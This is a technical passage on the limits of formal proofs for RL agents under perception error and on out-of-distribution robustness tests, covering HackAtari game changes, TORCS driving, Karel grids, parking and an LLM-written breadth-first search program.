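A proof that an agent never causes some outcome depends on the dynamics model being right. The one-line Pong model leaves out the edges of the screen, where the paddle can't move any further, and Bastani and colleagues found their counterexample in that part of their toy game. A proof over a code world model has the same weakness. If the program lacks a rule, as in the programs that passed every replay test and still lost, the solver proves the property for the program's version of the game, and the property may not hold in the real one.

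The proof also assumes that the extracted state is right. If a detector gets the state right 99% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, the chance that the state is right throughout 500 steps is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066,$$

which is less than 1%. For a 99% chance of 500 correct steps, the detector could make only about one error in 50,000 steps.

Real errors tend to come in runs. If the same 1% error rate came from runs of 50 steps, about 90% of episodes would contain no errors, but a robot that has an obstacle's position wrong for 50 steps in a row is probably in more danger than one that has it wrong for a single step. When the state is wrong, the proof no longer rules out failure, though the agent won't necessarily fail.

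### Extending proofs to perception

The simplest extension is to include the detector's error in the proof. Marzari and colleagues describe properties that must hold for every state in a neighbourhood of the measured one, to allow for sensor noise and state-estimation errors.

In the Pong example, suppose the measured $d$ can be off by 1 pixel and the ball again moves at most 4 pixels per step. With a threshold of 4, the paddle might stay still when the ball is actually 5 pixels below it, and the ball could then end up 9 pixels below. The proof works again with a threshold of 3. If the error can be as large as 2 pixels, no threshold works, because staying is safe only if the threshold is at most 2, and moving is safe only if it is at least 4. The Atari detection scores in an earlier section counted an object as found if the detector came within 5 pixels of its centre.

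A proof like this also needs a bound on the detector's error that always holds, and a detector that sometimes misses the ball has no such bound. Neural network verifiers can prove that small changes to a particular image don't change the output. But if the detector mistakes a tree for the player, the proof may only show that it makes the same mistake when the image is slightly brighter.

In 2021, Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer verified properties of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained a second network to generate the runway image for any position of the aircraft and fed its output into the first, so that a verifier could work with positions instead of pixels. The result holds only for images that the generator can produce, so it may not cover real images that contain rain, glare or another aircraft.

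An agent can also check both assumptions while it runs. In the Pong example, the model gives a range for the next value of $d$, and a measurement outside that range means the detector or the model is wrong. The agent can then switch to a cautious fallback, such as stopping, if the task has one. This check catches a ball that jumps across the screen, but not a detector that smoothly follows the wrong object.

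## Testing the agent outside its training conditions

Testing how an agent copes with conditions that no proof covers requires changing its environment and running it without further training. Papers on object-centric and programmatic agents often claim that these agents handle such changes better than ordinary networks. Two papers from 2025 tested this claim, one for object-centric agents and one for programmatic agents.

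### How to design a fair test

Suppose a designer speeds up the ball in Pong and also recolours the screen, and the agent starts to lose. The designer can't tell which change caused the losses, so a useful test changes one thing at a time.

A change made to test an agent should, if possible, make the game easier. A faster ball in Pong makes the game harder for people too, so a lower score could mean that the agent relied on a shortcut or only that the game is harder. If the opponent freezes after returning the ball, an agent that follows the ball should do at least as well as before. Earlier robustness tests mostly made tasks harder, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025). The designer still needs to check with human players that a change makes the game easier, because some changes meant to simplify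 a game do not.

A fair comparison between agents also requires the same type of input. If one agent reads object positions from the game's memory and another sees pixels, recolouring a paddle changes only the second agent's input. Differences in training time, reward or tuning can also make the comparison misleading.

It also helps to train a fresh agent on the changed game. If that agent fails too, the state probably lacks something the new game requires, so the original agent could not have succeeded either.

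Finally, raw scores need a baseline, because a change can make points easier or harder to earn for everyone. Let $M$ be the agent's score in the original game and $R$ the score of random play, and let $M'$ and $R'$ be the same scores in the changed game. Delfosse and colleagues measure the relative change as

$$\frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}.$$

In Pong, the pixel agent's score fell from 18 to −15 when the opponent froze. Random play scored −20.6 in both versions of the game, so the agent's lead over random play shrank by 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6.

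### Atari games made simpler

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that alters Atari games by changing values in the console's memory. The 2025 paper used it to test 12 kinds of agent, trained only on the original games, on 17 games with one to four changes per game. Each agent played 30 episodes per version, and the researchers averaged the middle half of the scores so that a few lucky games would not dominate.

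The human study covered 15 of the games, with one changed version of each. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its changed version for another 15, with a bonus for high scores. The paper is inconsistent about the number of participants (128, 134 or 160) and the total number of changed versions (30 or 32, with 32 listed in its table). Delfosse and Blüml's project page still describes the paper as a preprint.

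The table shows average scores before and after each change in the human study. The pixel agent learned with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The object-list agent used the same algorithm but received the class, position and bounding box of every object in the last two frames.

| Game and change | Pixel agent | Object list | SCoBots | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, player drawn as a paint roller | 1,052 → 271 | 357 → 301 | 116 → 116 | 115 → 360 |
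| Asterix, player becomes Obelix | 8,588 → 5,594 | 733 → 4,583 | 883 → 4,000 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 | 269 → 242 |
| Bowling, changed pins | 67 → 80 | 99 → 8 | 51 → 0 | 110 → 192 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 | 18 → 36 |
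| Frostbite, ice floes moved | 301 → 9 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 13,525 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| MsPacman, different level | 7,225 → 357 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 | 997 → 674 |
| Pong, opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 | −15 → −12 |
| River Raid, restricted firing | 16,186 → 933 | 2,175 → 200 | 2,230 → 2,741 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
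| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved | 1,406 → 1,158 | 278 → 239 | 335 → 266 | 238 → 287 |
| StarGunner, no mountains | 29,288 → 15,781 | 10,166 → 13,950 | 11,550 → 11,250 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

The pixel agent outscored people in 12 of the 15 original games. After the changes, people outscored it in 12 and scored about the same in Boxing. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the pixel agent usually failed to cross even though every car had stopped.

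People did better in 13 of the 15 games, which supports calling most of these changes simplifications. They did worse in MsPacman and slightly worse in Bank Heist, so the agents' failures in those two games count less against them.

The human gains come partly from practice, because everyone played the original game first. A group that played the original twice would have shown how much practice contributed. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the changed game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The averages are rough because only about ten people played each game. These limits make the size of the human advantage uncertain, but they don't explain why a trained agent's score falls to zero in an easier game.

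A poster by Delfosse and colleagues reports average losses on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 1. The pixel agents lost between 0.5 and 1.4 points, depending on the algorithm, and SCoBots lost 0.2, the least of any agent. The paper describes the SCoBots' loss as about 20%, which probably means 0.2 points rather than a fifth of their original score.

### What the object list protected

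Object-centric agents kept their scores when only colours changed. In Boxing, turning the player red lowered the pixel agent's score from 99 to −1 but didn't change the scores of the object-list agent or SCoBots. This is little evidence of what those two agents learned, because they read objects from the game's memory, and recolouring a boxer doesn't alter the positions they receive. An agent with a learned detector could still fail to detect the recoloured boxer, so a fair colour test would have to run the detector on the recoloured frames.

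When the gameplay changed, a list of objects helped much less. By the formula above, the median change over 14 games was −97% for the pixel agent, −96% for the object-list agent and only −1% for SCoBots. (This leaves out Kangaroo, where the object-list agent and SCoBots scored zero to begin with.) The list of objects therefore can't be what made SCoBots more robust, because the object-list agent had one too.

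Pong suggests a possible source of SCoBots' robustness. When the opponent froze, the object-list agent's score fell from 19 to −20, close to the worst possible, while SCoBots' score rose from 16 to 17. In the 2024 audit of Pong, SCoBots with the full list of objects had also relied on the opponent, and deleting it from the list ended that reliance. The SCoBots in this test were probably guided ones with a shortened list. If so, their robustness in Pong may have come from a person removing a misleading cue. But SCoBots also receive relations such as distances, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those relations from the effect of shortening the list.

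The SCoBots' losses were mostly either modest or near total, which the median doesn't show. They lost less than 30% of their lead over random play in nine of the 15 games, but between 85% and all of it in Bank Heist, Frostbite, MsPacman and Seaquest. In Bowling, they had no lead to begin with.

Even the nine successes need a closer look. Two are the colour changes in Boxing and Breakout. In Asterix, SCoBots gained 192% by the formula, but the change made points much easier to get, raising the random-play score from 219 to 2,063. SCoBots scored four times as much as random play before the change and less than twice as much afterwards. Subtracting the random-play score corrects for points that take no skill, but not for a change in how much each success is worth.

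SCoBots also started from lower scores than the pixel agent, which beat them in 16 of the 17 original games, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. In the changed games of the human study, SCoBots scored higher than the pixel agent in seven, lower in six and the same in two. In StarGunner, the pixel agent lost almost half its score but was still ahead, so an overseer who looked only at the percentage drop would choose SCoBots, the lower-scoring agent.

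The agents also differed in training, since the pixel agent learned from 200 million frames and the SCoBots of the 2024 comparison from 20 million. The new test may not have used the same SCoBots, because the guided ones scored 4,050 in Kangaroo in 2024 and those in the new test scored nothing. The paper's results are good evidence that one set of SCoBots was fairly robust, but weak evidence about how much performance is lost in exchange for that robustness.

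Some agents in the study received the objects as images. One of these, the "planes" agent, received a separate image layer for each object class, showing where those objects were. Its score went from 19 to 17 in Pong when the opponent was frozen, and from 371 to 390 in Breakout when the paddle and ball were red. In Asterix and StarGunner, it scored far more than the pixel agent before and after the change, with a fifth of the training. It still scored zero in Kangaroo without danger, Seaquest without enemies, and Bank Heist with two police cars.

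Agents given object-based input can even do worse than agents given pixels. In a second Boxing test, the boxers swapped starting positions. The pixel agent's score fell from 99 to 57, while the score of an agent that saw objects only as filled boxes fell from 96 to −65. Another pixel agent, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, stayed at 94. The IMPALA agent also scored 6 in the changed version of Pong, compared with 9 in the original, and crossed the road in Freeway without trouble. The researchers ran IMPALA on a different computer with different software, which could explain part of its advantage. Its results still show that an agent can learn robust behaviour in some of these games without an object list.

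### Different reasons for failing

An agent can score zero even if it didn't rely on a misleading cue. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers. When the enemies were removed, people scored 12,192, presumably by rescuing divers, but every object-centric agent and the PPO pixel agent scored zero. These agents had probably learned only to shoot, so they couldn't score without enemies.

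Kangaroo seems to be a similar case. In the earlier SCoBots experiments, agents had learned to collect points by punching monkeys instead of climbing to the joey. If removing the danger also removes the monkeys, an agent that relies on punching them can't score, which would explain the pixel agent's fall from 13,525 to 0. Giving such an agent a better list of objects wouldn't help.

SCoBots fail in MsPacman for a reason that an overseer could have predicted from the state. Their object list doesn't contain the walls, so the policy must have memorized where the training maze lets it go. On a different level, SCoBots scored 90 points, less than half the score of random play, with a reported confidence interval of exactly 90 to 90. An agent that repeats the same losing route in every game would produce such an interval. The pixel agent can see the new walls and still scored only 357, so adding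 walls to the state may be necessary but not sufficient.

### New numbers and combinations of objects

Object-based agents can lose most of their lead over random play when HackAtari changes the number of objects, even though one might expect a state divided into objects to help most there. In Bank Heist with two police cars, the object-list agent kept 5% of its lead and SCoBots kept 15%. All the pixel agents tested on this variant scored zero, while human performance hardly changed.

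Padding the input with zeros for missing objects may not help much here. When the enemies in Seaquest disappear, a long stretch of the input may become zero at once, a pattern that never occurred in training. Logic rules don't need such padding, but the HackAtari study didn't include an agent that uses them.

The evidence on new combinations from 2025 and 2026 is thin and comes mainly from world models. DLPWM's policies never reached the point of being tested on new combinations, and every model in the 2026 study of slot quality failed on new shapes.

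The planning functions that a language model wrote from counterexamples did much better on tasks larger than those in training, but they received a complete symbolic state and exact rules. The Atari agents had to learn their policies from a score, so there were many more ways for them to learn behavior that fails when conditions change.

### Programs and networks on unfamiliar racetracks

The claim that programs generalize better than neural networks goes back largely to 2018 experiments in the racing simulator TORCS. Verma and colleagues trained programs and networks to drive on one track and tested them on others. The programs from all three training runs finished every unseen track, while the networks from all three crashed.

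Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs survived because they drove slowly. A network that learns to take an easy track at full speed will fly off a sharper bend elsewhere. To test this, they changed one number, $\beta$, in the network's reward:

$$r = V\big(\beta \cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|\big).$$

Here $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the distance from the middle. The original experiments used $\beta = 1$. With that value, if the car points along the track and $d$ is 0.6, the reward is $0.4V$, so the car gains by going faster. With $\beta = 0.5$, the reward is $-0.1V$, so the car gains by slowing down until it is closer to the middle.

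The table shows lap times on the unseen tracks. The drivers in the first two rows had trained on G-Track-1 and those in the last two on Aalborg.

| Unseen track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 | 76% of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 | 69% of 13 |
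| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 | all 4 |

So a neural driver can handle unfamiliar tracks, and on Ruudskogen it was 33 seconds faster than the program. But the percentages count only networks that learned to finish their training track, which happened in 13 of 30 runs on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Of all 30 networks trained on G-Track-1, about a third could finish G-Track-2.

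The program succeeded in all three of its runs, which looks more reliable than that, but three runs are very few. A method that works half the time would succeed in all three runs one time in eight. In the later PROPEL experiment, with 25 runs per track, NDPS programs crashed as often as the networks they copied.

Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that faster programs, if the search found them, would not generalize. They didn't test this, which would require programs that lap the training track as fast as the original networks.

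### Larger grids and smaller inputs

In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues trained LEAPS programs for the grid world Karel on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids, then tested them on 100 × 100 grids. The programs still solved two of five tasks perfectly, while a network that saw the whole grid scored almost nothing on any of the five.

The two sides in that comparison had different inputs. Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the test with their sparse-input network, which had already matched or beaten LEAPS on the small grids. Like a Karel program, it observes only whether the cells in front of the agent and to its left and right are clear, and whether there is a marker where the agent stands. The network also needs the agent's last action as an input, because an agent going up a staircase can see the same surroundings as one going down.

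The table shows the average return on the large grids and divides the difference between LEAPS and the whole-grid network into two steps. The fifth column is the gain from replacing the whole-grid network with the sparse network, and the last column is the further change from replacing the sparse network with a program.

| Task, 100 × 100 | Network, whole grid | Network, sparse input | LEAPS program | Gain from sparse network | Gain from program |
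|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Maze | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| TopOff | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.21 | +0.99 | −0.79 |
| FourCorner | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | +1.00 | −0.55 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

The program had no advantage over the sparse network on these five tasks. The sparse network did at least as well on all of them and solved four completely.

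The smaller input helps so much because its possible values stay the same when the grid grows. Four yes-or-no observations allow 16 views, and the five possible last actions make 80 combinations. The sparse network receives one of these 80 inputs in any of the large grid's 10,000 cells, so for this network the large grid is mostly a longer version of the small one. A rule such as "follow the wall on your right" works in both. For the network that takes the whole grid as input, the input grows from at most 144 cells to 10,000.

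There are other differences besides the smaller input. Trivedi and colleagues had also given sparse observations to an LSTM, a recurrent network with a learned memory, but it scored at most 0.37 on the large grids and often failed on the small ones too. The simple network needs no learned memory, which makes it easier to train. Rajabpour and colleagues also tried 216 combinations of training settings, with three runs each, and chose the best by its return during training. The LEAPS scores come from the original paper, so similar tuning might have produced better programs.

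A condition in a program usually tests only one or two variables, while a network connects every input to every decision and can pick up accidental correlations. This sparseness is an advantage and explains why programs so often did better, but a designer can get the same benefit by training a network on a smaller state. On Karel, most of the generalization came from the state bottleneck, and the program's own contribution was that an overseer could read it.

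### Where a program may still have an edge

Parking is a harder case for networks. The car has to pull out of a space between two parked cars, and the gap is 12.0 to 13.5 units in training but 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. In 2020, Inala and colleagues reported that their state machines generalized to changed conditions where networks did not. Rajabpour and colleagues later trained 30 state machines and 15 networks and tested each from 100 starting positions per setting.

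| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Solved all 100 training positions | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 test positions | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The average success rates on the tighter gaps are almost equal, so a designer who picked a policy at random would do badly with either kind. The state machines do better in the last two rows. Apparently the same two machines solved every position in both settings, so a designer who kept only state machines with perfect training records would have had two that also handle the tighter gaps. The six networks with perfect training records would each have failed on at least one position with the tighter gaps.

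Two machines are weak evidence for a general advantage, and the two methods optimized slightly different objectives. The original task only checked whether a manoeuvre was safe and complete, so Rajabpour and colleagues had to write a reward for the networks. That reward penalizes distance from the exit at every step, which could discourage the reversing that a tight space requires. They found no network that generalized reliably, but a different reward might have produced one, as it did in TORCS.

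They also propose a task that should favour programs, because it requires a data structure that networks have trouble learning. In SparseMaze, the corridors are two cells wide, so following a wall no longer leads reliably to the goal. A language model, Qwen 2.5-Coder, wrote candidate programs, and an evolutionary search called FunSearch improved the best ones. After 21 rounds, the search had found a program that scored 1.00 on both the 20 × 20 training mazes and 100 × 100 mazes. A recurrent network scored 0.09 and 0.11, respectively.

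The program uses breadth-first search. It lists the cells one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. A queue holds the cells it has yet to expand. Because the search visits each cell at most once and never skips one, it finds a shortest path in a maze of any size, and this can be proved without running any tests. The part of the program that turns the path into moves and turns would need its own check.

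Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that such a search assumes the agent can jump around the maze, since the next cell in the queue may be far from the last one. The published code avoids jumps by completing the search on a map before the agent moves. The code reads the positions of the goal and every wall directly from the environment, and the language model's prompt included instructions for doing this. The network, by contrast, had to find the goal with the local view from Karel, a memory and a reward only on arrival.

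The program now receives far more information than the network, which breaks the rule of equal inputs that the same paper defends so well for Karel. The language model had also very likely seen breadth-first search many times in training, while the network was trained from scratch. The score of 1.00 therefore shows that a language model can recognize a textbook problem and write a solution that works at any size, but not how a program would do with the network's view of the maze.

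Giving the network the full map as well would make the comparison fair, and so would letting the program see only the neighbouring cells. In the second case, the program would have to build its own map while walking and physically return to a branch before exploring it, which breadth-first search does very inefficiently. A search that follows one corridor to its end before backing up would suit a walking agent better. It would also be a tougher test of whether the language model can adapt a known algorithm to what the agent can observe.
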